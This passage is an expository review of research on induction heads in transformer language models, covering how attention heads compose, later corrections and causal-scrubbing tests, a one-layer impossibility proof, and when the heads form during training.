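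Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. Multiplying out its attention score shows how:

$$(u_i+p_i)^T W_{QK}^{h_2}(u_j+p_j) = u_i^T W_{QK}^{h_2} u_j + \underbrace{p_i^T W_{QK}^{h_2} u_j}_{\text{Q}} + \underbrace{u_i^T W_{QK}^{h_2} p_j}_{\text{K}} + \underbrace{p_i^T W_{QK}^{h_2} p_j}_{\text{Q and K}}$$

A one-layer model has only the first term, which compares two tokens. The K term compares the current token with the information the earlier head moved to position $j$, so the later head can attend to a position based on information from elsewhere in the text. With 12 heads in the first layer, each side has 13 sources, so the score has 169 terms.

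V-composition changes what the later head moves and leaves its attention pattern alone. Expanding the logits of a two-layer model gives the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one term for every pair:

$$\sum_{h_2}\sum_{h_1} \big(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\big)\otimes\big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)$$

Each pair of heads has the same form as a single head, with the attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do whatever is useful at that distance. Similarly, a head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous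 clause to find the subject of the previous clause.

There are also many virtual heads. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 virtual heads made from two of them. An ordinary head uses a whole attention pattern and 64 dimensions, which is a lot for a small job such as checking whether earlier verbs are in the past tense. Elhage and colleagues therefore speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models.

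### Removing the virtual heads

In the two-layer model they studied, virtual heads turned out to matter little. One can't simply set a virtual head to zero, because the running model never computes it separately. Elhage and colleagues instead ran the model several times on the same text:

1. They ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed. They saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so only the direct path reached the logits.
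3. They ran it a third time, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The heads had computed those outputs from the embeddings alone, so this run included the direct path and each head acting individually, but no pairs.

Each further run would allow paths through one more head. In a two-layer model, a fourth run restores all the paths. The drop in loss from the third run to the fourth measures the virtual heads' contribution beyond that of the simpler paths, and it was small. The individual heads worth studying were those in the second layer.

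The experiment held the attention patterns fixed, so it did not measure the effects of Q- or K-composition. A second-layer head kept the pattern it had computed using the first layer's output, even in runs where that output never reached the logits. The next step was to find where those patterns came from.

### Scoring composition from the weights

For this, Elhage and colleagues used the weights. Their composition score is the size of the product of two matrices, divided by the sizes of the matrices themselves:

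$$\text{Q: } \frac{\lVert (W_{QK}^{h_2})^T W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F} \qquad \text{K: } \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F} \qquad \text{V: } \frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

The first formula has a transpose because the query enters the attention score from the left. Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average composition score for random matrices of the same shape.

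"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" includes a chart of a two-layer model in which a single first-layer head has strong K-composition with several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attends mostly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the token two positions back. The second-layer heads are the induction heads, and they often attend to an earlier copy of the token that is about to come next.

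### The algorithm on A B C D A

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A, where each letter is a token. B followed A last time, so a model that continues repeated sequences should now predict B. The two heads do this in three steps.

The previous-token head runs first. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into a subspace of the residual stream that the current token's embedding doesn't use. In the sequence "A B", position 2 then holds "B" in one subspace and "A came before" in another.

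**The induction head's QK circuit** then compares the current token with these records. The query at position 5 comes from the token A, and the keys come from the subspace that holds each position's predecessor. Only position 2 has A as its predecessor. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or about 97%:

| Position | Token | Predecessor on record | Score with the query at position 5 | Attention |
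|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | A | D | 0 | 0.7% |

Finally, the induction head's OV circuit copies B, the token at the attended position. If the circuit adds 4 to a token's logit per unit of attention, B's logit rises by about 3.9 and C's by about 0.03. This multiplies the ratio of B's probability to C's by roughly 48.

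The matrices for this example are simple enough to write out. Let the residual stream have eight dimensions, four for the current token and four for its predecessor. With $I$ as the 4 by 4 identity matrix, the following weights are enough:

$$W_E = \begin{bmatrix} I \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 5I \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

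The second matrix moves a token's identity from the first four dimensions to the last four. The third scores the current token at the query position against the predecessor at the key position. For a perfect previous-token head, the K term in the attention score becomes

$$t_i^T\,W\,t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^T\,W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,W_E = 5I$$

so position $j$ scores 5 if the token before it is the same as the current token, and 0 otherwise. The token at position $j$ itself has no effect on the score, although it determines what the head copies.

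A real context is much longer than five tokens. With 2,048 tokens, a match score of 5 would give the right position only about 7% of the attention, and reaching 97% would take a score of about 11. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in the 2021 model attend to a special start token and do nothing. If it has appeared several times with different followers, the simple algorithm splits its attention among them. (A head that in this way predicts each follower according to its frequency is sometimes called a statistical induction head.)

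The copying heads of a one-layer model rely on statistics learned in training about which tokens go together, whereas an induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text. For example, the tokenizer splits "Dursley" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* into " D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token.

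The induction head's attention pattern alone does not show that the A before B determined where the head attended. Gradient-based methods can miss this too, because softmax barely responds to small changes when one position already has nearly all the weight. At 97%, its slope is about a tenth of its value at 50%. Elhage and colleagues warn that such a method would therefore attribute little of the head's attention to the A before B.

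### Two checks on the explanation

Attention patterns on a famous paragraph are weak evidence because a head could produce them by relying on familiar phrases. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token.

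The second check used only the weights. If the algorithm is right, the OV circuit should raise the logit of the token the head attends to, and the matrix $W$ from the K term should favour matches between identical tokens. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by its eigenvalue scores for the two matrices, and all the induction heads had strongly positive scores for both.

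The eigenvalue result is decent independent evidence, even though the researchers had picked out these heads for their large K-composition. The composition score measures only size, and $W$ and $-W$ have the same size, so the selection could also have picked a head with $-W$, which would avoid matches. The selection also didn't involve the OV circuit. The earlier caveat still applies, since positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average.

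Olsson and colleagues extended the check to more small attention-only models. They measured each head's prefix-matching score, which is its average attention, on a repeated random sequence, to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They compared this score with a number calculated from the model's weights. That number is the sum of the eigenvalues of $W$, with each earlier head weighted by how consistently it attends to the previous token. The two measures correlated well, but the researchers could not reverse-engineer the heads this way in models with MLPs.

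### The 2021 correction

The composition chart in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" was wrong because of a bug in a library the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The team found the bug after publication, and Chris Olah, who led the project, added a correction to the paper.

To save time, the library reordered the factors of a matrix product. This is safe for eigenvalues, as in the copying scores, but it can change the Frobenius norm:

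$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1\\0&0 \end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{bmatrix},\qquad \lVert AB\rVert_F = 0,\quad \lVert BA\rVert_F = 1$$

For K-composition, the intended calculation was the first of these norms. The library instead returned a reordered version, such as the second:

$$\lVert (W_Q^{h_2})^T W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1} W_V^{h_1}\rVert_F \qquad\qquad \lVert W_V^{h_1} (W_Q^{h_2})^T W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}\rVert_F$$

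Both expressions contain $W_K^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}$, which is large when the later head's keys read what the earlier head wrote. The second also puts $W_V^{h_1}$ next to $(W_Q^{h_2})^T$, and their product is large only when the later head's query reads from the same subspace that the earlier head copied from. An induction circuit has this property because it compares the current token's identity with a copied token's identity. The team had accidentally computed something close to an induction detector, which filtered out other kinds of composition.

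The corrected chart shows more composition than the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of just the previous one. K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. According to Olah, the bug affected only this chart, so it doesn't change the results of the random-token test, the eigenvalue plot or the ablation of virtual heads.

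The error made the model look simpler than it is. The original text describes K-composition with a single first-layer head as the only significant composition in the model, and most other heads as roughly a collection of skip-trigrams. The first claim is no longer true, but the extra head fits the paper's remark that induction heads in other two-layer models match on more than one preceding token.

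### The composition score in larger models

Even the correct score can fail to pick out pairs of heads in which one passes information to the other. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to pairs that earlier experiments had identified in GPT-2 Small, and these did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

The researchers then split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one parts using singular value decomposition and scored each part separately. This recovered several of the known connections. In one head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. The method worked for the examples of Q- and V-composition but not for the example of K-composition, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head. This gap matters because the two-layer account depends on K-composition.

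Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, trace the noise to the score's weighting. A few directions in which a matrix is very large can dominate it, even if the two heads share little else. Their alternative ignores size and measures only how far the subspace that one head writes to overlaps with the subspace that another reads from. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the measure is

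$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^T U'\rVert_F^2$$

It equals the number of shared dimensions when the subspaces line up neatly. For GPT-2 Small's heads, it ranges from 0 to 64 and would average about 5 for two random subspaces.

In a two-layer attention-only model, this new measure was large for exactly two K-composition pairs, which linked the top two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The original 2021 score was large for only one of these pairs and relatively high for many other pairs. In GPT-2 Small, the new measure was also high for connections from previous-token heads to induction heads. So the induction circuit can be detected in the weights of larger models, but the original score is a poor tool for finding it there.

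### How much of the behaviour the algorithm explains

A circuit can exist and still explain only part of what its heads do. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by replacing parts of the model with what they should be according to the theory.

Adam Scherlis reported the first results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models, which often had one previous-token head and one induction head. The team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise from removing the head. For example, if removing a head raises the loss by 0.100 nats and idealising it raises the loss by 0.001, the idealised version recovers 99% of the difference.

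This was the figure for the previous-token head when it attended to exactly the previous token. For the induction head, the team used a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact matches of the form A B ... A, which recovered about 65% of the effect of the head's attention pattern. Allowing longer matches as well, where A B C ... A B leads to C, recovered another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the effect missing.

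Redwood Research later developed a stricter test, *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which internal values can be replaced with values from other texts without changing the behaviour. The researchers make all those replacements and measure how much of the performance remains. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Chan and colleagues applied this test to a model with two layers of eight heads, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. They measured loss only at tokens where induction helps more than bigram statistics do. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages below are shares of that 0.053 increase.

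The simple explanation makes a claim about each input to the induction heads. Their values and queries should depend only on the token embeddings, and their keys only on the previous-token head looking one token back. Tested one at a time, these claims recovered 90%, 51% and 79% of the difference. Together they recovered 35%. The researchers then relaxed the explanation in steps:

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
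|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the simple explanation allows | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads at the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the actual patterns of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

Much of the improvement comes from the fairly mundane behavior of several first-layer heads, which attend to copies of the current token. Since their input is just the embedding, attending to an earlier "Democratic" has the same result as attending to the current one. These heads therefore change the token's representation predictably, and the induction heads' weights are adapted to that change. When the researchers treated three of these heads as always attending to the current token, and went back to an average pattern for the previous-token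 head, they still recovered 86%.

The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, "ve" skips both and attends to "I". The head also behaves unusually after "a" and "an" and at full stops. A crude rule that sorted positions into typical and atypical raised the total from 86% to 89%.

The 35% figure is consistent with Scherlis's much higher figures because the two experiments tested different things. Scherlis replaced one head's attention scores and left the rest of the model as it was, while Chan and colleagues removed every other influence on the queries, keys and values at the same time. The percentages are also not true shares of an explanation, because they can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and they are lower when measured on all tokens. Still, the result means the three-step algorithm is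 a simplification, even in a model small enough for the researchers to know every head. When the Redwood team asked some of the original induction-head researchers to guess the figure, their guesses were roughly right.

### Fitting a token through a narrow channel

*How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model's vectors have too few dimensions for the simple algorithm to work for every pair of tokens A and B, as it is supposed to. Position 2 has to hold B and a copy of A in the same residual vector, and the induction head then has to send B through a value vector of perhaps 64 dimensions. At most 64 directions can be perpendicular to one another in that space, while the vocabulary has some 50,000 tokens. The eight-dimensional example above avoids the problem only because it has four tokens.

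The post tests this on a two-layer attention-only model. Each text contains a random pair A B among other random tokens and ends with A. The post then shuffles every token except the last, so that B almost never comes right after A, and measures how much the log-odds of B fall. The effect was quite strong for almost all of the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but its size varied a great deal between tokens. With the pair intact, tokens with embeddings similar to B's also became more likely, by roughly half as much as B did.

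Scherlis had also noticed some fuzzy copying between tokens with similar meanings. Both results suggest that the head copies a compressed version of B, although the post proposes two detailed accounts of the compression and finds that neither fits well. This imprecision is probably useful for many purposes, since a head that treats similar tokens alike can continue a phrase that isn't repeated word for word.

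### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

K-composition is one way to build an induction head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. This mechanism copies a token's position instead of its identity.

GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_i$ to the residual stream at the start, so a head can read it and move it like any other information. In the text A B C D A, the mechanism works as follows:

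1. At position 5, an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token, at position 1. It copies $p_1$ into the stream at position 5.
2. The induction head uses this to form its query, which is Q-composition. Its weights rotate $p_1$ forward by one step, so the query matches $p_2$.
3. The induction head attends to position 2 and copies B.

As with heads that attend to a fixed distance, the rotation works if the position vectors consist of sine waves.

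Anthropic's small models and models with rotary position encoding cannot use this route, because they do not add position vectors to the residual stream.

The two mechanisms give the same result on repeated random tokens, so the prefix-matching score cannot distinguish them. Searching the weights for K-composition with a previous-token head would find only the first mechanism. Removing the previous-token heads should disable an induction head that uses the first mechanism, but not one that relies purely on pointer arithmetic.

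### Why one attention layer is not enough

Both mechanisms need two attention steps, one to collect information and one to use it. In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 comes from the token B and its position. It carries no record that A came before, so the score between the final A and position 2 would be the same if the text had begun with D. (Olsson and colleagues supplied the missing record in an experiment with one-layer models, by blending each key with the one before it.)

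This argument concerns a single attention score. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit on how well many heads together can work around the problem. It defines the correct output at each position $i$ as the token right after the most recent earlier occurrence of the token at $i$, or a special symbol if there is none. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built Transformers, uses nearly the same definition but notes that there are several variants.

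The theorem concerns a one-layer Transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task for all sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

For a one-layer Transformer to solve the task, the product of its number of heads, dimension and bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the length $n$ of the text. A two-layer Transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. The one-layer model therefore has to be exponentially larger.

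The proof turns the Transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and has to output the bit $f_{i^*}$. Only Alice may send a message, and since she doesn't know which bit Bob needs, she must send at least $k$ bits to be sure that he can answer. Now arrange their information as one text of length $n = 2k+1$:

$$e_1\; f_1\; e_2\; f_2\; \cdots\; e_k\; f_k\; ?$$

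Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the text is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The only earlier "?" comes right before Alice's second bit, so a model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob needs.

At the last position, the output of an attention head is a weighted average over the whole text:

$$\frac{S_A + S_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Here $S_A$ is the sum of the value vectors at Alice's positions, each multiplied by its exponentiated score, and $Z_A$ is the sum of those exponentiated scores. $S_B$ and $Z_B$ are the same sums for the other positions. In a one-layer model, the keys and values at Alice's positions depend only on her own bits, and both people know that the final query comes from "?". Alice can therefore compute her sums without knowing $i^*$. She sends Bob the average $S_A/Z_A$ and the logarithm of $Z_A$, which takes at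 most $Cmp$ bits per head for some constant $C$. Bob adds his part and works out the model's answer. With $h$ heads, the message has $Chmp$ bits, and it must have at least $k$, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument fails for two layers. After the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions can contain information about Bob's symbols, so Alice can no longer compute her share of the second layer's average on her own. A previous-token head provides this information by recording next to each of Alice's bits whether a "?" came before it.

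The theorem holds for any query, key and value functions, any position encoding, and any function that turns the final vector into an output, so adding an MLP of any size after the attention layer would not help. It shows that a one-layer model cannot stay small and keep solving the task as texts get longer. But it does not rule out a one-layer solution at the size of the models in the 2021 paper. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and, say, 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the context is only 2,048 tokens. Sanford and colleagues cite separate experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task while two-layer models could learn it.

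## What changes in a model when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues could not identify induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs, so they studied how larger models changed during training. They saved copies of 34 models at intervals and looked at what else changed when induction heads appeared.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large Transformers. The hypothesis covers a looser version of the algorithm, because literal repetition could hardly account for that much. At a token A, the head finds an earlier token similar to A and raises the probability of something similar to what followed it. If the earlier text is in English and the current text is in French, this amounts to word-by-word translation.

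Olsson and colleagues grade their best evidence for a weaker and a stronger claim:

| Induction heads contribute | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for the paper's stronger claim about large models comes mainly from training curves, which show the heads forming at the same time as in-context learning improves. Of the paper's six arguments, this is the only one it rates "medium" for that claim. Changing the architecture so that the heads form earlier counts as weak evidence for large models. Examples of heads with sophisticated behaviour show only that the claim is plausible, and extrapolating from small models is an analogy. The researchers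 didn't remove heads from their large models, and they give their account of the mechanism no grade for this claim.

### Two tests for an induction head

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two behaviours on repeated random tokens, so that these heads can be followed through training without reading the weights. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

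"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calculates a head's prefix-matching score on a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times after a start token. For the copying score, it runs the head on 25 random tokens and multiplies the head's output by the unembedding matrix. It then subtracts the mean logit, sets negative values to zero, and calculates how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token rather than to the others in the sequence. It rescales the result to run from −1 to 1 and averages both scores over 10 sequences.

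To count as an induction head, a head has to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token it attends to. The copying heads of a one-layer model pass only the second test. Some heads in the largest models attend to the right token but mostly raise the logits of other tokens. Scores on the two tests form a continuum, although a clear group of heads scores far above chance.

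This definition covers only literal copying, so the researchers looked for heads that meet it and also do something more abstract. They describe three from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Behaviour on ordinary or structured text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats names and phrases | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
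| Matches lines of the same category | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The third head worked on lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line has a month or a colour and whether it has an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The translation head's low copying score fits the researchers' observation that it doesn't always raise the logit of the matching word directly. They suspect later layers process its output further. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

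In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, while in the 24-layer and 40-layer models most form before the halfway point. Tom Lieberum applied the same definition to the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models and found candidate heads mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### One early window

The small models have one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and were each trained on about 10 billion tokens. The researchers saved a snapshot of each every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens. The six full-scale models range from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each of these, with the number of training steps doubling between snapshots. They trained each model once.

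In models with at least two layers, the token-loss difference starts below 0.15 nats, rises abruptly to about 0.4 in one window early in training, and then stays roughly constant. A difference of 0.15 nats makes the correct token about 1.16 times as likely at the later position as at the earlier one, and a difference of 0.4 nats makes it about 1.5 times as likely. The change is also visible without choosing two positions. Before the window, the loss largely stops improving after about the 50th token of a text, but afterwards it keeps falling well past that point.

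The main argument puts this window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, which is perhaps 1 to 2% of a large model's training. The paper's section on model details gives 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Olsson and colleagues call the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice, and they report three other changes in the same window:

- **Attention heads.** Several heads' prefix-matching scores rise abruptly from near zero.
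- **Training loss.** The loss curve has a small bump, where loss falls more steeply than just before or after. This is the only place where the curve isn't convex.
- **Overall predictions.** The researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which such lists of numbers vary most, to plot each training run as a path in two dimensions. The paths turn sharply in the window.

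One-layer models show none of these changes. Their token-loss difference never grows much. The loss curves of small models with more layers first separate from the one-layer curves at the bump.

Changes in loss on individual tokens suggest what the models have learned. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, most of these changes involve repeated tokens. The model becomes much better at predicting the final piece of "Dursleys", which has already appeared several times. But it becomes worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions.

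### Other explanations for the same curves

The researchers tested whether the phase change depended on their dataset by training small models only on internet books, and these models also went through it. They also say that the window doesn't coincide with a scheduled change in the training settings. This is weaker evidence for the small models, because their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens.

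Apart from the books experiment, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would be. The sparse snapshots are a bigger problem for the full-scale models. They all had a snapshot at 2.15 billion tokens, and the four smaller ones had their next two at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so those four had only one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Two changes that happen between the same pair of snapshots could be a billion tokens apart.

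Even changes that happen at exactly the same time could have a shared cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when models first learn to pass information from a head in one layer to a head in the next. Induction requires that ability, but so do many other combinations of heads. Large models have more heads available for such combinations, so above some size these other heads could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The one-layer models can't separate the effect of induction from that of other combinations, because they lack every kind of composition between heads, not just induction.

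The "Mrs Potter" mistake is more specific evidence, since we wouldn't expect it from a general improvement in composition. It shows that induction contributes to the change in predictions, but a single anecdote can't show how much. The researchers estimate that over 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in the window, but they warn that it would be naive to attribute all of it to induction heads.

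Studying training provides information that experiments on finished models lack. Removing a head from a trained model tests whether the model needs that head at that point in training. As Barez and colleagues point out, this does not show that the ability developed because the circuit formed. To test that, researchers have to change when the heads form, or prevent them from forming, and see whether in-context learning changes too. Olsson and colleagues made a first attempt by blending each attention key with the previous token's key.

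### Why the score barely depends on model size

After the phase change, the token-loss difference is about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model. This is odd, because larger models generally do better, and they gained more from examples in GPT-3's few-shot results.

The puzzle remains when other token positions are compared. The difference between the loss at the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, and the loss at various earlier positions also varied only slightly between models.

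Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. For example, a small model might have a loss of 3.5 nats at token 50 and 3.1 at token 500, while a large model has losses of 2.5 and 2.1. The large model is one nat better at both positions, but the token-loss difference is 0.4 nats for both models. Olsson and colleagues think the large model's 0.4 nats are probably harder to gain, because it has already made the easier improvements. They can't explain why its greater ability and the greater difficulty cancel out so neatly.

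The same problem affects comparisons over time. A model's loss at token 50 keeps falling after the phase change, so its loss at token 500 must also keep falling to maintain the difference. That later improvement may come from mechanisms that didn't exist when the induction heads formed. The researchers accept that their argument is therefore stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

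Yin and Steinhardt later found a candidate for such a mechanism in Pythia, a family of open models released with many training snapshots. They examined eight snapshots of each of seven models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores soon levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads, whose output summarizes the task shown in the prompt and can trigger the same task elsewhere, appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, which fits the 2022 hypothesis, but it kept rising gradually until the end of training. Something other than the initial formation of induction heads must explain the later gains, but timing alone isn't enough to identify it.

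The set of induction heads can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. A head counted as an induction head if it paid at least 50 times as much attention to the correct token as to a typical other position. The number of induction heads settled early in training at between three and six. But of all the heads that were in either the first group to meet the threshold or the group that met it at the end, only about a third were in both.

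In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the typical attention to 3 times and 1 time, while other heads took over. In OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the overlap was low only because new heads joined. The snapshots are sparse (the first for OLMoE comes after 20 billion tokens) and the sets are small, so one head makes a large difference to the overlap. The result still supports the warning that the mechanism can change while the score stays steady.

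### Predicting when the heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size $B$ and context length $C$ largely determine when induction heads form during training. Batch size is the number of texts a model processes before each weight update, and context length is the number of tokens in each text.

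They trained models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text, and added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve. They took the point where the first line meets the second, which is where the score starts to rise sharply, as the moment of emergence. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. For the other 35, the number of updates before emergence was approximately

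$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so multiplying by $BC$ gives the number of training tokens:

$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, $B^{0.63}$ is about 5.74 and $C^{0.38}$ about 13.9, so $N$ is roughly 46 million tokens. Pythia's settings, a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, give a much later point in tokens but an earlier one in updates:

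| Batch size | Context length | Tokens per update | Updates before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | about 390 | about 820 million |

Training on more tokens per update reduces the number of updates the model needs, but less than proportionally. With a batch 64 times as large and a context twice as long, each update contains 128 times as many tokens, but the model still needs about one-seventh as many updates.

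Xu's measurements give a sense of what the prediction means for a real head. In Pythia 1B, the strongest final induction head paid less than the typical amount of attention to the right token after 0.54 billion training tokens. The ratio was 3.9 after 1.07 billion tokens and 172 after 6.3 billion. The predicted 820 million tokens falls where the rise begins, well before the head is fully formed. (This is not an independent test, because Pythia 1B is one of the 35 models behind the formula.)

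The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers depend on the tokens per update, which the researchers set and which varied enormously between models. In a stricter test, they fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77 and 93% of the variance, which is still very good for a formula based on two settings known before training starts.

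The exact exponents are less certain. When the researchers repeated six of their configurations with different random seeds and refitted the formula to those runs, the average exponents for $N$ became 0.53 and 0.41. With the refitted constant, these give about 57 million tokens for the first case in the table and about 690 million for the second.

Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. This agrees with the 2022 finding that small and large models change at about the same time, but there is less evidence for large models. All the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models with the same batch size and context length, so nobody has tested whether the exponents hold at that scale.

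The 2022 models fall outside the tested range. They had contexts of 8,192 tokens and initially processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of about 128. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads emerge after roughly 370 million tokens, well before either window in the 2022 paper. The slow increase in the small models' learning rate may have delayed their emergence.

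Another possible reason is that long contexts make the task harder, because they contain more distractors and the matching token can be further away. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this eventually outweighs the benefit of more tokens per update, in which case their formula holds only up to a certain length. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a minimal synthetic task, the time induction heads take to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

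The formula is also a reason to put less weight on the agreement between the 2022 models. Nearly all of them used similar settings, so their induction heads should form at similar times whether or not those heads drive in-context learning. Varying the batch size would be a useful test, because if the heads do drive in-context learning, the jump in the token-loss difference should shift along with them. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how well models complete repeated random sequences, and accuracy improved shortly after the heads' attention did. That task requires literal copying, so the result is weak evidence about in-context learning more broadly.

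### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

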